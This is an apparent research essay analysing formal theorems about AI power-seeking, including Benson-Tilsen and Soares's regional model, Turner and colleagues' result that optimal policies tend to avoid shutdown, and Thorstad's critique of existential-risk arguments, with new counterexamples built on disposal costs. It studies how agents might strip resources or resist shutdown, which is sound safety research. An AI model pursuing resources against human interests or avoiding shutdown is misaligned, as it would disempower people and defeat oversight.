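Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum. The bet wins $1 if Red Rum wins and loses $1 otherwise. A tipster offers a free forecast. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and Red Rum's chance of winning is 80% after a forecast of a win and 30% after a forecast of a loss. The overall chance is 55%, so betting without listening has an expected profit of 10 cents. Someone who listens can bet after a forecast of a win and decline after a forecast of a loss.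 Their expected profit is 60 cents half of the time and nothing the other half, or 30 cents on average, so the tip is worth 20 cents.

The proof is short in the form that Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives it. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. Someone who decides without the information has to choose one act for all results, while someone who has it can choose the best act for each. The theorem is the inequality

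the sum over k of [the largest g(k, j) for any j] ≥ the largest, for any j, of [the sum over k of g(k, j)]

In the example, the left side is 0.30 + 0 and the right side is 0.30 − 0.20. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the result. If Red Rum's chances were 70% and 60% instead of 80% and 30%, the gambler would bet after either forecast, and the tip would be worth nothing.

Ahmed and Salow say that "free" excludes anything the agent considers a cost, which seems to open the theorem to the same charge of triviality. But they argue that it isn't trivial, because it can fail. Imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. Someone who looks at it can only narrow the position down to three neighbouring ones. Two bets are on sale for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the position is an odd number, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, each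 bet is worth 50 cents to them, so they buy neither. If they look when the hand is at 53, they can't rule out 52 or 54. Two of the three possibilities are even, so they buy the bet on even and lose. They would buy the losing bet at every other position too, so they would do better not to look, even though looking is free.

Gallow describes an agent that would give up resources to avoid information. It wants only paperclips, and it will later have the chance to hand one over. An infallible predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if it was going to hand one over, and none otherwise. If the agent knows the prediction when it chooses, it will see no point in handing one over, so it expects to have received nothing. If it doesn't know, it will hand one over, because doing so is a sign that it received the 100. So it gives up 90 paperclips now to stay ignorant, hands over one more later and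 expects to finish with nine. This agent judges acts by what they are evidence for and can't commit its later self to a plan; if it could, it would keep the 90.

*Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities. These cases help with Gallow's dilemma about what counts as a cost. If a cost is anything that makes the agent worse off, looking at the clock isn't free, and Good's theorem is trivial. If costs are only such things as money, time and missed opportunities, the theorem isn't trivial, but it is true only under further conditions. Skyrms gives some of these: getting the information must not affect anything relevant to the decision, and the acts available afterwards must be equivalent to those available before. Skyrms's example of a violation comes from a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry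 and lights it to check, which leaves it unusable.

The second of these conditions is close to option inclusion. Like the theorem, Tarsney's propositions avoid the charge of triviality, because we can check whether one set of lotteries contains another without knowing what the agent wants or what it would count as a disadvantage. The charge of falsity is harder to answer, since Tarsney concedes that the containment rarely holds.

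Information is never completely free, but this hardly matters for the gambler. The gambler can calculate that the tip is worth 20 cents, and so should buy it for 5 cents and refuse it for 25. The theorem guarantees only that the tip's value isn't negative, but the reasoning behind it gives a figure to compare with the price. Similarly, a designer who knows what an agent is for could work out how much more the agent would achieve with extra resources if disposal were free, and compare this with the likely disposal cost.

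But that calculation requires knowing the agent's goal, so a claim about agents with almost any goal can't rely on it. The gambler's 20 cents depends on the stakes, and becomes zero if the gambler would bet regardless of what the tipster said. Under inclusion, many agents gain nothing from an extra resource, so any drawback makes them worse off for taking it. Only interiority provides a margin that doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

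Information is also easier to ignore than surplus. A gambler can ignore a tip by placing the same bet as before, but an agent that ignores a stack of charged batteries still has them.

Tarsney's other comparison is with infinitely repeated games, which theorists study although no real game is infinite. This example is less reassuring than Good's theorem. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if there is never a last round. If they know which round is the last, on the standard analysis they defect in every round, however many there are. A very long game is in one sense close to an infinite one, yet the prediction is completely different. The counterweight example has the same feature, since a tiny disposal cost turned a majority in favour into a majority against. The large battery example lacks this feature, so it is the better candidate for a useful idealisation.

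### Thorstad's view that the problem lies elsewhere

Thorstad's criticism would stand even if disposal were always free. Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a claim called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. This is a much stronger claim than that extra resources never hurt an agent, or even that they usually help.

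The 2024 paper applies the criticism to the regional model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent will strip resources from a region it is indifferent to if it can do better elsewhere by using them. They also prove a version for regions the agent cares about to a limited degree, in which the gain elsewhere has to exceed the most the agent could lose in that region. Thorstad finds neither result surprising, and compares the first to grinding up coffee beans every morning while caring little about their welfare. An agent that cared nothing for people would treat them no better. But the argument for catastrophe is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including ones that do care about people. For those agents, the theorems imply only that they will make trade-offs between regions. Most people who manage resources do that, and it would be alarming only if the trade-offs went as far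 as disempowering humanity.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy universe of bits. The agent can destroy bits in one region to get energy for setting bits in another, and each region has a weight representing how much the agent cares about the bits there. Thorstad points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. If the designers gave a low weight to the region where people live, the agent would strip it of resources. If they gave it a high weight, then by the same theorems the agent would move resources into that region from the others. The theorems provide no reason to expect a low weight.

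Thorstad also suggests some simple safeguards. The agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be a moral catastrophe, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². An act worth 100 with a γ of 0.1 would then count for 10 or 1. Designers could also have the agent ignore any act whose γ is too low. These safeguards depend on the designers succeeding in giving the agent the rule and on the agent estimating γ well, and Thorstad accepts that there is much more to say about them. But Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show such measures would fail, so anyone who thinks they would needs a separate argument.

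A further objection is that the model's agent is wise enough to overcome all human opposition but cannot consider reasons not to. Moral philosophers have developed many ways to resist objectionable trade-offs, such as rules that forbid some acts whatever their benefits. A superintelligent agent could presumably understand these, and Thorstad asks why the model should leave them out.

The 2026 paper makes similar objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Building on Gallow's results, Thorstad argues more generally that theorists can't draw strong conclusions about what agents will do from almost no assumptions about what those agents want or how they are trained.

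Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept much of this, because their claim about stripping regions for net resources covers only AI systems that have no preferences about what happens there. Thorstad accepts that this claim is plausible but objects that it isn't new. Disposal costs matter to the claim because they are among the costs that could outweigh the gain, but they matter much less to whether an AI system would be indifferent to people, which is what Thorstad doubts. Thorstad's restatement of the model keeps the rule that unspent resources carry over to the next step, and none of the five challenges in the 2024 paper concerns that rule.

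## Where the proofs rely on free disposal

The rule that unspent resources carry over is one of several features of the regional model that together amount to free disposal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares build these features into the definitions that precede their theorems, and never group them as an assumption about surplus. Five of them matter:

1. The agent can leave part of its pool unallocated.
2. Unallocated items carry over to the next step intact, which is free storage.
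3. Utility depends only on the states of the regions, not on the pool.
4. Idle items have no effect on any region, because neither transition function takes them as an input.
5. HALT needs no resources. The agent can therefore finish with any number of items left over, by allocating nothing and halting.

Free storage is strictly a separate assumption, but the proofs also use it, because a plan may depend on items saved earlier. Option inclusion follows from the rules of the universe when all five features are present, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki have to state the conditions for it separately.

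It might seem that the model also needs larger allocations to permit more actions, but it doesn't. Suppose the gate's motor jams when it receives four units of energy, so that "close the gate" is in A₁({e₁, e₂}) but not in A₁({e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄}). An agent with all four tokens can still close the gate, because it chooses the allocation and can send two. The actions within its reach in region 1 are those that some part of its pool permits:

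the union of A₁(S) over all subsets S of the pool R

This union never shrinks as R grows, however erratic A₁ is. For the same reason, V(x) never decreased in the first example of satiation, where the agent could use any smaller amount.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't mention this point, but it follows from their definitions if the action in region i must come from Aᵢ(Rᵢᵗ), the actions that the region's own allocation permits. Their text states this requirement. However, one line in their list of feasibility conditions has Aᵢ(Rᵗ), which uses the whole pool. Taken literally, that line would mean that an agent with four tokens could not avoid jamming the motor, and extra items could do harm. The proofs need the version with the region's own allocation.

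### Lemma 1: the extra items lie idle

Lemma 1 compares two plans. The original plan, b, takes only null actions in region i, so it gets nothing new from there. The new plan, c, copies b in every other region but in region i carries out a cheap lunch compatible with b. Lemma 1 states that c is feasible and that, if the agent is indifferent to region i, U(c) = U(b).

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this by induction on the time steps. Let Rᵗ be the pool at step t under plan b, and Qᵗ the pool under plan c. Let Oᵗ be everything that b allocates to regions other than i, let Gᵗ⁺¹ be everything those regions return, and let Pᵗ be what the lunch uses. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

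1. Both plans start with the same pool, so Q⁰ = R⁰.
2. Under b, region i returns nothing that b didn't send there. The next pool therefore satisfies Rᵗ⁺¹ ⊆ (Rᵗ − Oᵗ) ∪ Gᵗ⁺¹.
3. Suppose Qᵗ contains Rᵗ. Then c can allocate Oᵗ exactly as b does and still has Pᵗ available for the lunch. It leaves everything else in Qᵗ unallocated.
4. The lunch returns all of Pᵗ, and the unallocated items carry over. The other regions return Gᵗ⁺¹, as before. So Qᵗ⁺¹ ⊇ (Qᵗ − Oᵗ) ∪ Gᵗ⁺¹.
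5. Comparing this with line 2, Qᵗ⁺¹ contains Rᵗ⁺¹. Lines 3 and 4 therefore apply again at the next step, and c is feasible throughout.
6. Every region other than i goes through the same states under both plans. The agent is indifferent to region i, so U(c) = U(b).

The proof uses free disposal at line 3, where c leaves its extra items unallocated, and again at lines 4 and 6, where the other regions behave as if those items didn't exist. Line 6 also requires that the utility function not depend on the pool. Line 4 also relies on free storage, because if idle items disappeared between steps, Qᵗ⁺¹ might lack an item that b had preserved by keeping it in region i, and c could then run short later.

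For example, suppose the gate agent starts with {e₁, e₂, e₃}, and a solar panel in the desert takes e₃ and returns {e₃, e₄} one step later. Plan b spends e₁ and e₂ to close the gate, and halts with e₃ in its pool. Plan c does the same at the gate but also runs the panel, and halts with e₃ and e₄. Both score 1. The proof requires that e₄ can remain in the pool without affecting the gate, the desert or the score.

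The extra items under c include those the lunch has produced. They may also include items in region i that b has destroyed but that remain under c, because a null action can use up what the agent puts in. The source of the extra items does not affect Lemma 1, since any extra items are harmless, but it matters for Theorem 2.

### Theorem 1 inherits the assumption

Theorem 1 states that if b is an optimal strategy, the agent is indifferent to region i, and the region has a cheap lunch compatible with b, then some optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region i. If b already takes one, the theorem holds without free disposal. Otherwise, by Lemma 1, there is a plan c that includes the lunch and has the same utility as b, so c is also optimal.

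Corollary 1 covers free lunches, which are compatible with every strategy, so it holds whatever the agent wants in the other regions. Of the paper's results, it comes closest to applying to agents with any goal.

Both results show only that taking the resources is one of the agent's best options. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that it may be very hard to rule out that the agent will act in the region. The conclusion depends on an exact tie between b and c, which even a tiny disposal cost would break.

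### Theorem 2: the rival plan's leftovers

Theorem 2 is stronger, because it concerns every optimal strategy. Let u be the highest value the agent can achieve in the regions other than i using only its own pool and what those regions return. Suppose that:

- some plan b for the other regions is worth more than u, but needs extra items;
- region i offers a cheap lunch compatible with b;
- the items that b needs are among those the lunch produces, and arrive in time.

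If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy then takes a non-null action there.

Suppose the gate agent has only e₁, and closing the gate takes two tokens. Without the desert, the gate stays open, so u = 0. But if the panel can turn e₁ into {e₁, e₂}, the agent can run the panel, close the gate on the next step and score 1. Strategies that get nothing new from the desert score 0, so none of them is optimal.

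The general proof has two halves. In the first, Benson-Tilsen and Soares combine the lunch with b to make a complete plan, d. If uᵢ is the constant value of region i, then U(d) = U(b) + uᵢ, which is more than u + uᵢ. This half uses free disposal in a familiar way. The lunch has to produce at least what b needs, and d leaves any excess idle.

The other half of the proof must show that d is better than any strategy e that takes only null actions in region i. Benson-Tilsen and Soares delete region i from e and keep everything e does elsewhere. They say the shortened plan is feasible "by simply leaving unallocated the resources" that e had sent to region i. The shortened plan uses no outside resources, so it is worth at most u. Therefore e is worth at most u + uᵢ, which makes it worse than d.

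That remark about leaving resources unallocated also relies on free disposal. Suppose the rival e puts e₁ into a machine that rakes the desert, and the machine burns it up. Raking is a null action, so e is the kind of strategy that the proof must show can be beaten. After the raking, e has an empty pool, but the shortened plan still has e₁. The proof treats the two plans as equally good at the gate, which is valid only if having e₁ does no harm there.

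This use of free disposal is easy to miss because the surplus belongs to a plan that takes nothing, and it appears only because the proof deletes a region. The theorem is about resources taken from region i, so a reader looking for harmful surplus will naturally check the output of the lunch instead. The word "null" is also misleading, since it suggests an action without consequences, when such an action can destroy everything the agent allocates to it. If idle items were harmful, a rival plan could use region i to get rid of them. It would then do better than its shortened version, and possibly better than u, so the proof would lose the upper bound it depends on.

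### Theorem 3 and its margin

Theorem 3 drops the requirement of indifference. Let Δuᵢ be the largest difference in value between any two states of region i. If b is worth more than u + Δuᵢ, and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, then every optimal strategy still takes a non-null action in region i. The proof is a chain of inequalities:

U(d) ≥ U(b) + (lowest value of region i) > u + Δuᵢ + (lowest value of region i) = u + (highest value of region i) ≥ U(e)

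d beats the rival e even if d leaves region i in its worst state and e leaves it in its best. The last inequality again requires the shortened version of e to be worth at most u, so Theorem 3 relies on free disposal at the same points as Theorem 2. The margin Δuᵢ can't offset harm that idle items do outside region i, because all of it is already used to cover damage inside the region.

| Step | What it uses | Results affected |
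|---|---|---|
| The pool under the new plan always contains the old plan's pool | Unallocated items carry over intact | Lemma 1, Theorem 1, Corollary 1 |
| The old plan runs unchanged in the other regions while extra items lie idle | The agent may leave items unallocated; idle items don't affect regions | Lemma 1, Theorem 1, Corollary 1 |
| The old and new plans have equal utility | Utility ignores the pool | Lemma 1, Theorem 1, Corollary 1 |
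| The combined plan works even if the lunch produces more than it needs | The agent may leave items unallocated; idle items don't affect regions; utility ignores the pool | Theorems 2 and 3 |
| Deleting region i from a rival plan leaves its value elsewhere unchanged | Unallocated items carry over intact; the agent may leave them idle; they affect neither regions nor utility | Theorems 2 and 3 |
| Every plan can end with items left over | HALT needs no resources | All of them |

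Benson-Tilsen and Soares state each rule in the middle column, but they do not match the rules to steps. The proof of Theorem 2 is the only one in which they mention leaving resources unallocated, and they give no sign of regarding this as a substantial assumption.

### An argument that leaves no surplus

The paper's result about a toy universe of bits does not assume that surplus resources are harmless, so not every result of this kind needs that assumption. Each region has m bits. The agent gets one unit of energy for each bit it burns, and spends one unit to turn a 0 it cares about into a 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent is indifferent to region h and the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in region h.

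Suppose instead that two bits in region h survive. Then the agent could have done better. If a 0 remains outside region h, the agent could have burned one of the surviving bits and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains outside region h, the agent must have burned at least one bit in a region it cares about, because region h alone could not have powered all the flips. It could have burned one of the surviving bits instead, and used the other to set the bit it kept to 1 if necessary.

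The agent in this argument spends each extra unit of energy as soon as it gets it, so none sits idle. The argument relies on there always being something left to improve. The gate agent differs because it has one job and may have energy left over when it finishes.

### Power in Markov decision processes

The best-known alternative to the regional model has no pool of resources at all. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with Markov decision processes like the one in Dolgov and Durfee's delivery example, except that the reward, R(s), depends only on the agent's present state s. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. V*(s) is the highest total that the agent can expect starting from s. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

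POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over possible reward functions

The definition of power subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its present state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

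To compare states in general, Turner and colleagues look at the futures available from each one. A future is a record of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The futures of s contain a copy of the futures of s′ if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future available from s′ into one available from s. Turner and colleagues prove that s then tends to have at least as much power as s′, whatever the discount factor. The copy need only include futures that are uniquely best for some reward function, since an agent can do equally well without the others.

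The definition of "tends to" starts with any probability distribution over bounded reward functions and considers all the distributions that result from shuffling which states get which rewards. State s tends to be more powerful than s′ if s is strictly more powerful under at least as many of these distributions as s′ is. The proof swaps the labels to pair each distribution under which s′ is more powerful with a different one under which s is. The crucial step is again the copying argument, which is valid because of containment.

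Turner and colleagues never discuss free disposal, but anyone who uses their theorem to show that resources bring power has to assume something very similar. Their model has no separate pool of resources, so the agent's stock has to be part of the state. "Gate open, two units" and "gate open, four units" are then different states, and the futures of the richer state must contain a copy of the futures of the poorer one. They do if the agent with four units can make all the same moves while holding the extra two. Each state with two units then has a counterpart with four, and swapping their labels gives the required copy.

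This version of free disposal guarantees less for any particular agent than the regional model does. An agent may place a high reward on having exactly two units, because the theorem is about the number of reward functions and doesn't require them all to agree.

### When discarding takes a step

Now suppose the agent must spend one time step getting rid of the surplus before it can do anything else. An agent that starts with two units (the "poor" state) can move the gate to "open" or "closed" on its next step, and the gate then stays there forever. An agent that starts with four units (the "rich" state) must first drain the battery to two. Every future from "poor" visits two states, "poor" itself and one position of the gate, while every future from "rich" visits three. No relabelling can turn a record of two states into a record of three, so containment fails, even though the rich agent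 can still put the gate in either position.

The loss is small if the agent is patient. Let every reward be between 0 and 1, and define W(s) = (1 − γ)V*(s), which puts the value of a state between 0 and 1 as well. The rich agent can always drain the battery and then do whatever the poor agent would have done, so

W(rich) ≥ (1 − γ)R(rich) + γW(poor)

Subtracting both sides from W(poor) gives

W(poor) − W(rich) ≤ (1 − γ)(W(poor) − R(rich)) ≤ 1 − γ

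With γ = 0.99, the agent therefore loses at most 0.01 from the surplus, whatever its reward function. If draining takes k steps, similar reasoning gives a limit of 1 − γᵏ, which is just under 0.1 for ten steps and γ = 0.99. The limit holds if draining always works and the surplus has no effect afterwards.

Turner and colleagues prove a closely related bound for power. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and all rewards are between b and c, then the power of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). They state this for reversible moves, and draining a battery may be irreversible. But each half of their proof uses only one direction of travel, so the half for moving from "rich" to "poor" shows that the power of "rich" is at most (c − b)(1 − γ) below that of "poor".

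However, the bound limits the size of the loss, not how many agents suffer it. In the gate example, the power of "poor" under a single reward function is the larger of the rewards for "open" and "closed". The power of "rich" is a weighted average of that reward and the reward for "poor", with weights γ and 1 − γ. So "rich" has more power only if "poor" has the highest reward of the three. This is true in one-third of the ways to assign three different rewards to these states, and "poor" has more power in the other two-thirds, for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. One wasted step is therefore enough to reverse the direction of the theorem, although the difference in power shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

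At γ = 1 the difference disappears. Turner and colleagues' separate result for that case compares only the patterns of visits an agent can keep up in the long run. Both "rich" and "poor" lead to the same two patterns, staying in "open" forever and staying in "closed" forever, so a one-time delay doesn't matter.

A delay can still affect which state such an agent moves to. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one state has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3 when γ = 1, and every long-run pattern available from the lower-power state is also available from the higher-power one. Yet moving to the higher-power state is optimal with probability 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the other, because for most reward functions it is a detour. An agent might likewise decline a larger stock of resources that it could later discard, because it can get what it wants sooner without them.

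### The conjecture about resources

Turner and colleagues' theorems show that optimal policies tend to keep options open and, in many environments, to avoid being shut down. In the discussion, they extrapolate from these results and conjecture that "when γ ≈ 1" optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents, but they don't claim to have proved this. Thorstad points out that they offer no extended argument for the conjecture.

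One possible argument is that states with more resources contain copies of the futures available from states with fewer. This would require showing, for the environment in question, that the agent can carry the extra resources without disturbing its other plans. Turner and colleagues list a similar problem for future work. Irregular randomness in an environment can make exact similarity hard to satisfy, so they hope for results about sets of long-run patterns that are "almost similar".

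The condition can also be satisfied too easily. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of everything available elsewhere, and by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. But Thorstad argues that anyone who gives this reply can no longer infer much from counting states, including in the case of shutdown.

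Surplus raises the same difficulty. If a modeller records the number of idle units in the state, "gate closed" becomes a separate state for each possible number of idle units. These states count as extra options in the theorem, but an agent that cares only about the gate gains nothing from them.

Later work relaxes a different assumption, that agents act optimally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* covers only optimal agents, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utilities of outcomes. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains both sets of results and adds that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake. These extensions cover more agents, but someone applying them to fuel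 or money would still have to establish that an agent with more of that resource has a larger set of options.

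## Which conclusions fail when surplus has a cost

Free disposal can fail in several ways, and the regional model's theorems don't all fail together. Three changes to the rules cover most of what the proofs rely on:

- (a) The agent pays a fee on its surplus.
- (b) The agent must allocate its whole pool at every step.
- (c) Idle items alter regions that the agent cares about.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not consider any of these cases. The derivations below are new. Each changes one rule of the model and shows how that affects the original results.

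### The Bit Universe

The effects are easiest to see in the toy universe of bits, which is small enough to work through by hand. Burning an intact bit, whether a 0 or a 1, permanently turns it into X, which stands for disorder. The agent may burn at most one bit per region at each step. It may also use a unit of energy to flip an intact bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

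Burning a bit is a free lunch because it adds a unit of energy to the pool and takes nothing from it. Flipping a bit is a null action because it yields no energy.

The original result was that if the regions the agent cares about start with at least m zeros, the agent burns all or all but one of the m bits in a region h with weight 0. The proof also requires the agent to start with no energy, a condition that Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not state. If the agent started with m units of energy and those regions had exactly m zeros, it could set them all to 1 without burning any bits in h.

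If h has a positive weight, at most one of its bits ends as a 0, because with two zeros left the agent could burn one and use the energy to set the other to 1. It is harder to guess which bits the agent burns elsewhere. It might burn a 1 in a region it values little to set a 0 in a region it values highly. But if a third region, of intermediate weight, also contains a 0, the agent does better to burn that one, since a 0 is worth nothing. The region it values least then keeps its 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent never leaves h alone, whatever its values are.

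### A case with energy to spare

A surplus can arise only if there are more bits to burn than zeros worth setting. Suppose region h has four intact bits and weight 0, region a has the bits 1, 1, 0, 0 and weight 1, and the agent starts with no energy. Since m is four and only two zeros are outside h, the original result doesn't apply.

Without h, the agent's best score is 3. It burns one of the zeros in region a and uses the energy to set the other to 1, which leaves 1, 1, X, 1. It can't score 4, because burning any bit in region a leaves only three intact. With two units from h, it can set both zeros to 1 and score 4. One unit from h doesn't help, since setting a single zero also gives 3.

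Theorem 2 applies here, with u = 3 and a plan worth 4, so every optimal strategy takes energy from h, but the theorem doesn't determine how much. Under free disposal the agent scores 4 whether it burns two, three or all four bits of h, because spare energy in the pool doesn't lower the score. Leaving half of h intact is therefore as optimal as stripping it completely.

The agent now incurs a penalty of 0.1 for every unit in its pool when it halts, and we assume for now that it uses energy only to set zeros in region a.

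| Bits burned in h | Spare units at the end | Best score under free disposal | Best score with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.8 |

Burning exactly two bits is now best, so the fee preserves half of region h. A higher fee would not preserve more, because an agent that burns only two bits has no surplus to which the fee applies.

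### Resources that come only in large lots

The result changes if the agent can only burn h whole, getting either four units or none. With a fee of f per spare unit, the agent scores 4 − 2f if it burns h and 3 if it doesn't, so it does not burn h when f exceeds 0.5.

When lots are larger, a smaller fee is enough to make the agent refuse them. The agent still needs only two units, which together raise its score by 1. If the smallest lot contains 12 units, ten are spare, and the agent refuses the lot at any fee above 0.1 per spare unit. If the smallest lot contains 102 units, the agent refuses it at any fee above 0.01. But if energy comes in single units or pairs, the agent can take exactly what it needs, so no fee on surplus will stop it.

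The sunlight and plant matter that Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite as reasons for an agent to strip the Earth come in small lots, because an agent could collect either from as many square metres as it liked. A fee on surplus would therefore give the agent a reason to stop once it had enough, but would not deter it from starting. Lot size could protect a region only if the agent had to take much more than it could use, for example because the extraction machinery worked only on a very large scale.

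Indivisible resources also make the agent's choice harder to compute. In Dolgov and Durfee's model, the delivery company must budget for a mechanic in full even if its policy is unlikely to use one. Dolgov and Durfee prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any policy within the limits earns a given reward, which puts the problem among the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check. If only the *expected* use of each resource counted, the problem would resemble a knapsack problem with divisible goods, which linear programming solves in polynomial time.

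### How the agent can escape a fee

So far the agent has used energy only to set zeros, but the rules of the Bit Universe don't require this. Suppose it burns all of h, sets both zeros in region a and has two units to spare. It can use both units by flipping a 1 in region a to 0 and back, which leaves the region unchanged. The pool is empty when the agent halts, so it incurs no penalty and scores 4. If it burns only three bits of h, it can use the single spare unit to flip the fourth.

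Burning two, three or four bits is therefore equally good again, as under free disposal. An agent that can burn h only as a whole will do so no matter how high the fee is. The detour does not lower the agent's payoff because only the final state counts.

Charging for storage along the way doesn't prevent the escape if the agent can burn one bit per step. It spends the first two units on the zeros as they arrive, the third on flipping a bit off and the fourth on flipping it back on, so no unit ever sits idle. The fee affects this agent only if it is charged when a surplus unit enters the pool, whatever the agent does with the unit afterwards. In the worked case, the first two units would be free and each later one would incur a fee of 0.1. The table and the threshold of 0.5 for burning h whole then hold without any restriction on how the agent spends its energy.

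Surplus energy is harder to waste in Thorstad's restatement of the Bit Universe. The agent can burn only 1s, and can use energy only to turn a 0 into a 1. Because it can't flip a bit off and on, it can waste a spare unit only by setting a 0 whose value doesn't matter to it.

A modeller who removes free disposal from the rules about the pool may reintroduce it through the list of actions, because any action that uses up items without changing anything the agent values is a way to dispose of them freely. A fee on surplus also leaves the agent no worse off if it can be met from the surplus itself. For example, if storing each spare unit uses up another spare unit, storage is no longer free, but disposal still is, because the pool shrinks without changing the agent's score.

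### The theorems with a fee on arrival

Let F(π) be the total fee that the agent pays under strategy π, which is never negative. The fee doesn't affect which strategies are feasible, but the agent now maximises

N(π) = U(π) − F(π)

Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 can fail for any positive fee f. Suppose region a starts as 1, 1, 1, 1, so the agent has no use for energy and scores 4 by halting at once. Region h still offers a free lunch, but every unit from it is surplus, so burning one bit lowers the score to 4 − f. Every optimal strategy therefore leaves h alone, but Corollary 1 implies that at least one takes resources from it.

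The fee breaks Sienicki and Sienicki's condition that existing options must remain available without additional cost. It also gives the agent a reason to avoid options. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that no expected utility maximiser would take a risk to get the smaller of two nested sets of lotteries. But this agent would give up anything worth less than f to avoid receiving a spare unit.

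Theorems 2 and 3 survive if the gain is large enough to cover the fee as well. In the notation of Theorem 3, b is the plan that needs extra items, d combines it with the cheap lunch that supplies them, u is the best result outside region i without them, and Δuᵢ is the largest difference in value within region i. The repaired theorem keeps all the other conditions and replaces the margin with

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ + F(d)

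Every optimal strategy then takes a non-null action in region i. To prove this, let e be any strategy that takes only null actions there, and let minᵢ and maxᵢ be the lowest and highest values of region i.

1. The combined plan is worth N(d) = U(d) − F(d), which is at least U(b) + minᵢ − F(d).
2. By the new condition, this is more than u + Δuᵢ + minᵢ, which equals u + maxᵢ.
3. Deleting region i from e leaves a feasible plan that uses no outside items, so U(e) ≤ u + maxᵢ.
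4. Fees are never negative, so N(e) ≤ U(e).

Therefore N(d) > N(e), and no such rival is optimal. Setting Δuᵢ to zero gives the repaired Theorem 2.

Line 3 holds only because u excludes fees. The rival may have thrown something away in region i, and its shortened version might owe more in fees because it still has those items. If u were net of fees, the rival could therefore be worth more than u + maxᵢ, and the proof would fail. Excluding fees sometimes makes the condition stricter than necessary. If every strategy must pay at least F₀, perhaps because the agent receives an unwanted delivery at the start, F(d) − F₀ can replace F(d) in the condition.

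In the worked case, u = 3, U(b) = 4 and Δuᵢ = 0. An agent that burns all of h incurs 2f in fees, so the condition is 1 > 2f, which gives the same threshold of 0.5. If the agent can stop after two bits, it incurs no fees and the condition holds for every value of f.

The repaired theorem still guarantees only one non-null action, so the agent may leave most of the region untouched. It doesn't support Benson-Tilsen and Soares's broader claim that an agent with no preferences about a region will strip it whenever this yields net resources. For example, burning the third bit of h adds a unit to the pool but lowers the agent's score.

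### When the agent must use everything

Now remove the fee, and require instead that the agent's allocations include its whole pool at every step. It may be able to park surplus in a region that hands it back, but not indefinitely, because every strategy must finish with HALT in all regions. The model guarantees that HALT is available with an empty allocation, but doesn't say whether it is available with any other. Suppose it isn't. The agent can then halt only when its pool is empty. (If HALT accepted any allocation, the agent could send its leftovers anywhere on the last step, and the new rule would have much less effect.)

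Without free disposal, an agent with leftover resources may have no legal way to halt. With two tokens, the gate agent closes the gate, halts and scores 1. With four, it can still close the gate, but if nothing in its universe uses up the other two tokens, it has no feasible strategy. The model predicts that an agent will use its best feasible strategy, so it makes no prediction in this case.

Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 can fail in the Bit Universe if the agent must use up any energy it releases. Let region a start as 1, 1, 1, 1 again, with no energy in the pool, and let h have a single intact bit. Halting at once scores 4. If the agent burns the bit in h, it must use the unit of energy released, and the only intact bits left are the 1s in region a. It has to turn one of them into a 0, which lowers the score to 3. Burning a second bit would release the energy to flip the 0 back, but would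 destroy one of the four bits in region a. Every optimal strategy therefore leaves h alone despite the free lunch.

Theorem 2 fails too. In a counterexample with the same region a, h has four intact bits and the agent starts with one unit of energy. Using only region a, the agent must use its unit to flip a 1 to 0, so u = 3. If it burns one bit of h, it gets a second unit and can flip the bit back, which gives 4. The conditions of Theorem 2 hold, so every optimal strategy should take a non-null action in h. But the agent can also score 4 by sending its original unit to h, flipping a bit there, which is a null action, and halting. The original proof assumes that no strategy limited to null actions in h can score above u, but this one does, because it disposes of the unit in h.

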